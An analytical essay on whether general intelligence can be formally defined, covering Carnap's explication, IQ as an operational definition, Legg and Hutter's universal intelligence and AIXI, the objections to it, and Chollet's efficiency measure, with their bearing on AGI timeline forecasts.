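# Whether general intelligence can be formally defined, and what that means for AI timeline forecasts

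## What a formal definition of intelligence would have to do

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that has this ability at or above the human level. Researchers have been trying to build such a system since the 1950s, and people have been trying to predict when they will succeed for about as long. A timeline forecast gives the probability that a stated milestone will be reached by a given date.

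Forecasters do not agree on what counts as AGI. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, defines it as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. OpenAI's definition, quoted in *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that fails at many tasks nobody pays much for could still meet OpenAI's definition, and one with the abilities Davidson requires could cost too much to meet his. CeSIA points out that OpenAI's definition also leaves open which humans and which tasks count. So two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen in AI laboratories up to 2050 and still give different dates for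 AGI because they define it differently.

The field of artificial intelligence began with the conviction that intelligence can be described exactly. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed a summer study based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be ...". Some people conclude instead that any attempt to define intelligence formally rests on a word without an exact meaning.

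The conjecture is more modest than it sounds. It applies to each feature of intelligence separately, and the proposal lists several, including language, abstraction and self-improvement. It could be true even if no single score covered them all, and even if the descriptions shared no common principles or ran to a million pages. Under the conjecture, a precise description of a feature is enough to build a machine that simulates it, but might not be necessary.

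### A measure, a theory and a way of building

People who ask for a "formal definition" of intelligence may want any of three things. A formal measure is a rule that assigns any system an intelligence score or verdict without human judgement. A compact theory is a short set of general principles from which one could derive how intelligent systems work, as physicists derive the motion of the planets from the laws of mechanics. A construction method is a procedure that produces an intelligent system, whether or not anyone has a measure or a theory. Writers who ask whether intelligence is "formalisable" are asking whether it has a measure or a theory, often without saying which.

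People learned to make fire, measure its heat and explain burning at different times. They made fire for many thousands of years before anyone could explain it. In the seventeenth century, instrument makers built thermometers, which ranked hot things by number, though there was no settled account of what heat was. The explanation of burning as combination with oxygen came in the late eighteenth century. Similarly, farmers bred cows that gave more milk, and could measure the milk in a pail, long before anyone had a theory of heredity. But they could not work out in advance how far breeding could change a trait.

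Human intelligence evolved mainly through natural selection, as Gignac and Szodorai (2024) note in *Defining intelligence*. That process involved no designer and no understanding of the product, which is good evidence that intelligence can be produced without a compact theory behind it. It is weaker evidence that engineers could do the same, because they have far less time than evolution had and choose their methods on purpose.

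### Carnap's four tests

Experts have mostly failed to agree on a definition of intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai cite a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen definitions, although 52 professors later signed an editorial containing a single definition. That definition was essentially a list of abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly, and they object that listing examples does not identify what the examples have in common.

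If there is no fact for rival definitions to match, we need another way to choose between them. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced this problem in 1950 with the word "probability", and his answer has become the standard one. He proposed replacing a vague notion with an exact one instead of looking for its true meaning, and he called this *explication*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the modern example of the word "planet". By 2006 astronomers had found several bodies that resembled the nine accepted planets, but had no binding rule for classifying them. The International Astronomical Union then decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded only Pluto from the original nine. Astronomers had chosen a clearer concept that kept most of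 the old usage, rather than discovered that Pluto had never been a planet.

Carnap gave four tests for a replacement:

- *Similarity.* People should be able to use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed. Zoologists took whales out of the class of fish, and the concept was better for it.
- *Exactness.* The rules for using the new concept should be precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
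- *Fruitfulness.* The concept should figure in many general statements, such as empirical laws or theorems. "Temperature" does this far better than "warm".
- *Simplicity.* The definition, and the laws that contain it, should be as simple as the other three tests permit. Carnap used this one mainly to break ties.

Each of the four is a matter of degree, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, there is no "correct" replacement, only better and worse ones for a purpose. This weakens the complaint that intelligence "cannot be defined". If the complaint means that no exact concept will match the everyday word, it is true, but it is equally true of "fish" and "planet". To be a serious objection, it would have to mean that every exact replacement loses too much of the old notion or is unfruitful.

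"Intelligence" may also be one word for more than one notion. Carnap found that people arguing about probability were using the word for both the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and he argued that no broader concept covers both. If "intelligence" is similar, perhaps with more than two notions under it, the search for one definition would fail because the word is ambiguous, and the failure would be little evidence of how hard general intelligence is to build.

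The best-known objection to Carnap came from the philosopher Peter Strawson, who wrote that to put a scientific concept in place of an everyday one is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many of the original problems came from vague language, so nothing was lost by dropping them. This reply is of limited help to forecasters, because people who read a forecast of AGI want to know about something they already care about, such as how machines will affect their work or safety. A forecast about an exact substitute that had little to do with those concerns could be correct and still be useless to them. Similarity therefore deserves more weight in forecasting than Carnap gave it.

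### "Intelligence is what the tests test"

The most famous replacement for the everyday notion of intelligence came from psychology. After the United States Army tested recruits on a large scale during the First World War, people argued publicly over what the scores meant. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, objected that an intelligence test does not measure intelligence the way a ruler measures length, because people have learned to isolate length in any object but have not learned to isolate intelligence. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He argued that psychologists had to begin by treating measurable intelligence as whatever lets a person score well on the tests.

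He based this on observations of test scores. When a large group took a test, their scores differed widely. People who retook it could hardly change their scores however hard they tried, and another test showed roughly the same differences between individuals. Each test was a battery of smaller ones, for arithmetic, verbal relations and so on, and the smaller tests correlated with one another less strongly than whole batteries did. Psychologists explained the pattern by supposing that each small test draws on a special ability plus a factor common to all of them. Adding up the scores should roughly cancel out the special abilities and leave the common factor.

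Boring's definition is operational, meaning that it consists of a procedure observers can carry out and agree on. It does well on Carnap's criterion of exactness, at least for people, because two examiners who give the same test to the same subject will get nearly the same score. The definition does not specify which test is the right one, but the test batteries largely agree, so the choice does limited harm.

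Boring's definition does badly on similarity, as he acknowledged. He called it narrow and wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word. Competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that the definition leaves out infants, animals and anyone who cannot communicate with an examiner. Chen also cites the Flynn effect, the rise in average test scores from one generation to the next, which he puts at 5 to 25 points. Many scholars doubt that people have become that much more intelligent.

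The concept of intelligence is fruitful for people because test scores correlate with school results and much else, but it may not be as fruitful for machines. Boring wrote that an animal that escapes from a puzzle box has shown a special ability, and that the box does not count as an intelligence test until someone establishes that escaping correlates with other abilities. The same condition ought to hold for AI. We can predict the same things about a machine that scores 130 as about a person with that score only if high scores go with other abilities in machines as they do in people. Chen gives two reasons to doubt that they do. Engineers have built systems specially to solve IQ problems, and a system's training data may contain the test questions or something close to them.

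Chen argues that defining machine intelligence by IQ score is less simple than the one-sentence definition suggests, because an IQ score is a weighted sum of subtests that testers then adjust to the spread of human scores. The adjustment distorts a machine's score, so a rise from 50 to 55 could hide a large technical advance.

Boring meant his definition to stand only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". But it gave psychologists something close to a formal measure for one species, even though they had no compact theory of how minds work.

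### Six definitions graded

Chen, who works at the University of Tokyo, applies Carnap's tests to six candidates in search of a definition that would allow fair comparison between people and AI systems. He argues in prose and awards no marks. In condensed form his verdicts are these:

| Intelligence as | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Weak: leaves out infants and animals | Good, unless machines get separate tests | High for people, doubtful for machines | Poor, despite appearances |
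| Solving complex problems | Mixed: close to how AI researchers use benchmarks, but rewards narrow specialists | Poor: "complex" has no agreed meaning | Doubtful: examiners may not know the answers to the hardest problems | Very good |
| Maximising reward | Weak: a laundry robot might dirty clothes in order to wash them | Doubtful: "reward" differs between people and machines | Weak for comparing people with machines | Among the best |
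| Adapting to environments | Weak: lets in bacteria and viruses | Can be high | Doubtful: nobody can test every environment | Very good |
| Learning efficiently | Weak: children would outrank adults | Doubtful: "learning" differs between people and machines | Satisfactory on testing | Weak: assumes unlimited data and computing power |
| Predicting | Incomplete: a weather-forecasting system would count | Some doubt: people and machines predict differently | High | Very good |

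None of the six passes every test. The recurring complaint about exactness is that a word such as "reward" or "learning" means different things for a person and a machine. The adaptation view has the most support among specialists. Chen cites a 2018 survey in which 56% of respondents endorsed a version of it, the highest share for any of nine definitions.

At least one of the grades looks unfair. Chen marks down learning efficiency for assuming unlimited data and computing power. But the AI researcher François Chollet's definition, as Gignac and Szodorai quote it, measures how efficiently a system acquires skills "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". A system that needs more experience to reach the same skill scores lower, which is nearly the opposite of assuming unlimited data, so the poor grade hardly applies to Chollet's definition.

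Chen proposes his own definition, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which says intelligence is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The second half rules out a weather-forecasting system, which predicts but gains nothing from its predictions. He divides prediction into a slow, deliberate kind and a fast kind that responds to a stimulus, and he calls the capacity to benefit "gainability". To compare a laundry robot with a person, an examiner would put both in the same simulated world, ask each when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, and check how wet the clothes ended up.

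This definition has some appeal as a replacement for the everyday notion, but it is not a formal measure. Chen gives no formula, and no rule for ranking a subject that predicts well and gains little against one that predicts badly and gains a lot, though he allows that the latter may still be highly intelligent. He also lets each subject's own values determine what counts as a benefit, which raises the same difficulty he found with reward, that nobody can compare inner rewards between a person and a machine. The examiner could assign everyone the same goal, as in the laundry test, but that amounts to an external reward, which he had also found inadequate. He defends the definition's exactness by arguing that it resembles human prediction more closely than its rivals do, but that argument concerns similarity rather than exactness.

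Chen also holds that the AI agents now in wide business use are not intelligent, because they lack deliberate prediction or gainability. He bases this on his definition and his description of current systems and ran no test, so forecasters should not treat it as a measurement of AI progress.

A forecaster wants something different from what Chen wants. Carnap distinguished concepts that sort things into classes ("warm"), compare them ("warmer") or assign them numbers ("25 degrees"). A fair comparison between people and machines requires at least a comparative concept. A forecast of AGI needs only a concept that sorts systems into classes, provided that observers can agree on whether a given system counts as AGI.

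### Terms from computation and forecasting

The mathematical attempts at a definition rest on two ideas from the theory of computation. The first is the *Turing machine*, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determine what the head writes, which way it moves and when the machine stops. As far as anyone knows, this simple machine can carry out every procedure that any computer can. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run the program of any other. Turing also proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

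The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has low complexity, because a program of about one line can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the reference machine changes these lengths by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the object, though for short objects that amount can be larger than the lengths themselves. No program can calculate the complexity of every object, because confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing which shorter programs ever stop. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for universal intelligence uses Kolmogorov complexity to set the weight of each environment. It measures only a program's length, and a short program may take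 longer than the age of the universe to run.

In forecasting, a *probability distribution over dates* gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each year, with some probability reserved for "never" if the forecaster thinks that possible. The *median* is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. It doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster's median for AGI is 2040. The same forecaster might give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2032 and a 25% chance that it still hasn't arrived by 2080. A forecast may also not reach 50% within the period it covers. Davidson's central estimates in 2021 were about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so his distribution had no median this century.

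He based those figures on *reference classes*, sets of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. One class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He deliberately left out any judgement of how close AI already was to AGI. The inputs he found plausible still gave probabilities for 2036 ranging from 1% to 18%, which he attributed to the subjectivity of choosing the classes and relating them to AGI.

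### Two inferences from the lack of a definition

One argument about timelines is that AGI must be far off because we cannot define intelligence. CeSIA quotes the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna on a related argument, which dismisses the risks of AI because intelligence is not well defined. She advises talking about capabilities instead. The timeline argument assumes that people cannot build what they cannot define. This is a natural assumption for anyone who follows the Dartmouth plan of describing each feature of intelligence and then programming it, since they cannot program a feature they have not described. But it does not hold in general, because people made fire and bred cattle without formal definitions of either. These examples don't settle whether AGI can be built without a definition. It might instead be like the Moon rocket, which engineers could hardly have aimed without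 the laws of mechanics.

The other argument is that we cannot forecast AGI because we cannot define it. CeSIA itself comes close to this when it claims that you cannot measure something without defining it, or reliably track it without measuring it. If "define" means agreeing on what intelligence is, the history of mental testing counts against the claim that measurement requires a definition, because psychologists were measuring something stable while they still disagreed about what intelligence is. If "define" means specifying a measurement procedure, the claim is sound, but an operational definition is then enough. It remains unclear whether anyone can write one for AGI that observers will apply in the same way and that stays close to what people care about.

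Someone who says that AGI is far off because nobody can define it is making a forecast, so it is hard for them to also argue that AGI can't be forecast without a definition.

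## Checking a mathematical definition: universal intelligence

The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one statement, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then replaced each phrase with a mathematical object to get an equation that measures the intelligence of any system that can receive signals and act on them.

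### The parts of the equation

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever the agent deals with, such as a chess opponent or a factory floor. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a *reward*, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the current situation is, and the agent replies with an action. The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of signals. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. The agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons, since how it works inside doesn't matter.

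Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. In each round the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one. A more capable player keeps track of the results and changes the guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester cannot explain a goal to a dog, or to most machines, but can reward the right behaviour. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. The environment determines what earns reward, so almost any task can be set up this way.

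Legg and Hutter next need a measure of success in one environment, which depends on how much weight early rewards get. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. Legg and Hutter reject it because someone would have to choose the rate, and at any given rate, tasks that need longer planning would hardly count. Instead, they admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The agent's success in an environment, V(μ, π), is then its expected total reward.

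The "wide range of environments" is every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight. Each environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits on a chosen reference machine, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

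The definition favours simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Anyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that use Occam's razor to score higher on average.

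Together these parts give the *universal intelligence* of an agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

To find an agent's score, we multiply its expected total reward in each admitted environment by that environment's weight, then add up the results.

For simple agents, the ranking agrees with common sense. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, which has a tiny weight, and badly in nearly every other environment, so its score is very low. An agent that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward scores higher. An agent that remembers the last two cycles instead of one generally does better again, as does one that also plans two steps ahead.

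### AIXI, the agent with the top score

The agent that maximises Υ is called AIXI, and Hutter described it before the measure existed. It starts by treating 2^(−K(μ)) as the probability that it is in environment μ. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so environments that predicted the observation become more probable and the others less. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments still possible.

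AIXI scores highest on Υ because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from AIXI's equations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent has the maximum score exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no agent does better on average given the starting probabilities. "Most intelligent" therefore means best according to one set of starting probabilities.

An agent can score highest on that average and still do badly in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents outperform AIXI in our environment on Earth because they start with a lot of knowledge about it. A purpose-built driving system would be a better choice than AIXI for driving a car, even though it would do worse than AIXI at tasks unrelated to driving.

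### The choice of reference machine

The weights and the ranking of agents both depend on the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, a card game and a maze, and two agents with the invented scores below. On the first machine the card game has a complexity of 2 bits and the maze 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. The second machine swaps the complexities.

| | Card game | Maze | Υ on first machine | Υ on second machine |
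|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.103 | 0.234 |

On the first machine, A's score is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/32, or about 0.231, which is more than twice B's. On the second, B's score is three times A's. The only difference is the language used to describe the environments. The same environment can have a shorter description in one language than in another, just as a card game takes fewer words to explain in a language that has a word for "deck".

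A change of machine can alter complexities by no more than a fixed number of bits, so the choice of machine matters little for pure prediction. A predictor that uses these weights on a sequence with a computable pattern makes a limited number of mistakes, and a different machine adds only a fixed number more, even if the sequence goes on for ever. But a fixed number of bits in K becomes a fixed factor in the weights, which can change a ranking. In the example, 3 bits made a factor of 8, which was enough to reverse the ranking.

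*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For AIXI built on one machine, we can define an environment in which its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. A computer can simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum. We can then choose a second reference machine on which the environment is so simple that it gets 99.9% of the total weight. Measured on the second machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

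They also found that experience need not correct bad starting weights. For any behaviour that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing, the weights can favour an environment that acts normally as long as the agent sticks to that behaviour but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. An agent that conforms never sees evidence against this threat, so the probability it gives to the threat never falls. AIXI with these weights will conform as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. A predictor avoids this problem because it sees the right answer each time, whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

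It follows that AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another, and that any behaviour a program can carry out, including doing nothing, scores almost the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. The concession is notable because Hutter invented AIXI and helped define the measure.

Defenders reply that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter themselves describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already accepted that the choice of machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, and they suggested keeping the machine simple. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, added that a very powerful agent such as AIXI will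 score well on any machine if it can practise on sample environments before the test. The 2015 results concern agents that get no such practice.

I think this reply succeeds against the most extreme cases, but it needs a criterion for a natural machine, and nobody has found one.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone still has to choose the standard. This requirement also might not exclude the bad machines. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, a machine on which AIXI follows an enforced behaviour unless it expects a reward below a thousandth needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Translation the other way is also short if the enforced behaviour is simple,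 such as doing nothing.

### An attempt to approximate the measure

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, the sum has infinitely many terms, and each term is an expectation over interactions that may never end. AIXI is uncomputable for similar reasons, so it is not a method for building an intelligent agent.

Legg and Hutter accept this for the sake of a good definition, and compare the problem to defining randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that counted as random. Legg and Hutter therefore argue that we should define intelligence in the strongest way possible and accept imperfect tests of it, which is the opposite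 of Boring's approach.

Legg and Veness built such a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided calculating complexities by generating environment programs at random, one bit at a time. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so simpler environments get more weight. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled programs.

They adapted their reference machine from BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. Rewards ran from −100 to +100. To exclude programs that never stop, they discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle; about 90% stayed within the limit. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

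They tested six agents. One acted at random. Another, called Freq, tracked the average reward of each action and ignored what it observed. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation. The last was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. Every agent except MC-AIXI, which needed far more computing time, faced 10,000 sampled programs.

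When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials the scores were lower and MC-AIXI no longer led, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. MC-AIXI scored higher when it did more planning. Letting it use more history seemed to stop helping at a depth of about 8, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

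The agents also kept the same order after changes to the number of symbols on the tape, the size of the observations and the layout of the signals. This is some evidence that the measure behaves sensibly on an ordinary machine, but these were all small changes to one language. Legg and Veness acknowledge that trying only one reference machine gave them a single data point. They also tested agents whose order they thought they knew, whereas a forecaster would need the test most for systems whose order is in dispute.

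They also discuss other machines. A language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists. A machine with three-dimensional space and realistic physics could make each challenge about as likely in the test as it is in life, but it would be much harder to develop. This machine would probably suit forecasters best, since they care about what AI systems will do in this world. But its designers would have to decide which features of the world to include, and a formal measure was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

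### The objection to Occam's razor

Even after the machine is chosen, the definition needs a reason to give simple environments more weight. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of relating intelligence to how well an agent makes decisions across many environments, but they reject the weights. They find "simplicity" vague because people mean very different things by it. They also know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Nature contains both simple things, such as particles, and complex things, such as the galaxies they make up. Machine learning researchers have a respectable argument for preferring simple models, but it is about which methods predict well outside their training data and does not assume that the truth is simple.

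Υ is less open to the charge of vagueness than scientists' general appeals to simplicity, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once we fix the machine. But it is still unclear which machine to use.

The charge that the weights have no foundation is harder to answer. A partial answer is that some such bias is unavoidable. If infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, all but finitely many must have almost no weight. But this doesn't explain why each extra bit of program length should halve an environment's weight, or why the weight should depend on program length at all.

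Legg and Hutter could also say that the weights are like marks in an exam, which reward good reasoning whether or not it succeeds. In one of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", and the player keeps each note by answering yes. An intelligent player says yes to the thirteenth note without hesitation, and the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter hold that yes was still the intelligent answer. This defence works only if relying on simple patterns is good reasoning, which Dominitz and Manski dispute.

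Their alternative is standard decision theory. A decision maker has a set of options, each with a value in every possible state of the world. The decision maker should first discard any option that is *dominated*, meaning that another option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. There are generally several reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, but no single best way.

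Comparing agents in this way, without weights, gives no ranking. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Whenever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one of them forever for its choice and gives the other nothing. Hutter had earlier proved that no agent dominates AIXI, but this does not set AIXI apart, because the same is true of every agent. The result also means that if two agents perform differently in even one environment, some reference machine ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and the mathematics does not determine which weights to use.

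### Two newer definitions

Two more recent proposals drop the weighted sum over all environments. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, July 2025) defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce more of them. The formal version uses a chosen set of "distinguishers", which are judges or programs that score each item from 0 to 1. A system is ε-intelligent with respect to the concept if every distinguisher's overall scores for the system's output and for the originals differ by at most ε. For example, an image generator is intelligent with respect to Ghibli-style images if judges can hardly tell its pictures from real Studio Ghibli frames.

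This definition needs no reference machine or Occam's razor, and people can apply it if the distinguishers are practical to run. But someone has to choose the concept, the distinguishers and the scoring rule. The result also applies only to the chosen concept. Ng cites pigeons that learned within 15 to 30 days to classify images of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy. Under this definition they are intelligent at that task, but this doesn't show whether they are intelligent at others. More general intelligence would cover a wider range of concepts, but he gives no rule for weighing one range against another, which is the problem the weights in Υ were meant to solve.

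A photocopier that returns the original examples gets a perfect score, because each distinguisher gives identical items the same score. Ng accepts that systems that rely on memory can count as intelligent, but most people would want a definition of *general* intelligence to exclude the photocopier.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, April 2026) excludes it by design. Choi defines a system's *intelligence density* as log N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length of its full description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help describe the other. A system "knows" a subject if N grows without limit as the problems get larger while C stays fixed.

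For example, a table of single-digit products takes about 700 bits and has a density of about 0.01, and extending the table lowers the density. The multiplication method taught in school takes about 800 bits and works for numbers of any length. Its density is about 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and about 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising as the numbers get longer, so the method counts as knowledge of multiplication and the table only as partial memorisation.

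Choi's verdict depends less on the reference machine than Υ does, because changing the machine shifts description lengths by at most a constant, which does not affect whether a quantity grows without limit. He still uses Kolmogorov complexity to define independence, but argues that rough bounds are enough in practice. The density also depends on the chosen subject and level of description, such as synapses or molecules for a brain.

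The larger problem for forecasting is that Choi's criterion is too easy to meet. He classifies a multiplication program, a chess engine, a large language model and a human brain as all "knowing" their subjects, so a forecaster who used the criterion as the milestone would have to report that machines reached it decades ago. Their densities differ, but not in a way that helps the forecaster, because a small specialised program scores higher on its one subject than a brain with some 10¹⁴ bits of synapses. Choi regards the brain's lower score as a consequence of its breadth.

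### What a forecaster can use

Universal intelligence does very well on Carnap's test of exactness once someone has fixed the reference machine. It shows that general intelligence can have a formal measure, at least on one reasonable reading of the term, but it doesn't settle whether real minds resemble AIXI.

The equation sets no human-level threshold, and Legg and Hutter do not know what a person would score. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might match or beat us overall. Legg and Veness describe experiments that hint at this. Other researchers gave people and machines small environments with randomly generated structure, and the people did no better than basic Q-learning, a method from 1989. Legg and Veness suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms.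 If people scored as modestly on Υ, a machine could pass the human level without being able to do most human jobs, and "human-level Υ" would be a poor milestone for an AGI forecast.

A score also doesn't measure how hard an agent is to build. Legg and Hutter left computing resources out of the definition because we would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. Even an absurdly large table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. Leike and Hutter use such a table to prove that computable agents can come as close as we like to the top score. The table stores what AIXI would do for a certain number of steps, after which the agent acts arbitrarily. So AIXI's being uncomputable does not rule out high scores for machines. But the table grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the proof includes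 no practical way to fill it in, so the proof doesn't help forecasters estimate when machines might reach such scores.

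## Checking definitions built for measurement: learning efficiency and ability profiles

Under universal intelligence, an agent that looks up its answers in an enormous table can score as well as one that works them out. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed a definition that distinguishes the two. He argues that developers can produce skill at any fixed task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. He therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its knowledge and practice into new skills.

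### Chollet's formula

In Chollet's setup, an intelligent system practises a task and then produces a *skill program*, a fixed procedure for doing that task. The final test runs the skill program without further help from the system. If a training method produces a neural network that plays chess, the method is the intelligent system and the network is the skill program. Any intelligence therefore belongs to the method, although the network has the skill.

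Chollet then takes the shortest program that does the task well enough and considers where the information in it could come from. He uses Kolmogorov complexity to define three quantities:

- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system already has before it starts practising.
- *Experience* is the share that practice offers, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system. A slow learner that misses a useful fact and needs to see it again uses up more experience than a fast one.
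- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share still missing from the system's initial knowledge combined with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. If that program also passes the final test, the difficulty is zero.

Each task then contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The full measure averages this over the system's possible courses of practice and over all tasks in a chosen range, giving more valuable tasks more weight.

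In an invented example, two systems each start with 20% of the solution to a task with a difficulty of 0.4, and both reach a skill of 1. The first needs experience worth another 30% of the solution, so it scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. The second needs experience worth another 60%, so it scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. A third system has the whole solution built in. It does the task perfectly but scores 0 because there was nothing left to generalise.

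Chollet's definition also gives less credit to simplicity than universal intelligence does. In one of his examples, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both points, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Other points could have favoured the short rule, so the example shows only that the simplest rule that fits past data can fail on new data.

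Chollet thinks we can measure intelligence only over a stated range of tasks, and he rejects the idea of a single absolute scale for all possible minds. For AI, he recommends the range of tasks that people can learn. This suits forecasters, who mostly care about human tasks. But someone still has to choose the tasks and their values, which he calls subjective. The formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can calculate exactly and which depends on a reference machine. Like Carnap, Chollet is looking for a useful definition, and he does not claim that his is the "one true" definition.

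Efficiency is also only part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The difference matters in forecasting because an employer automating bookkeeping needs a system that keeps the books correctly, even if it took a million examples to learn. Efficiency matters more for work with few examples to learn from.

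### From the formula to the puzzles

Nobody can calculate the formula, so Chollet published a set of puzzles to stand in for it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic understanding of objects, goals, small numbers and shapes that people seem to be born with.

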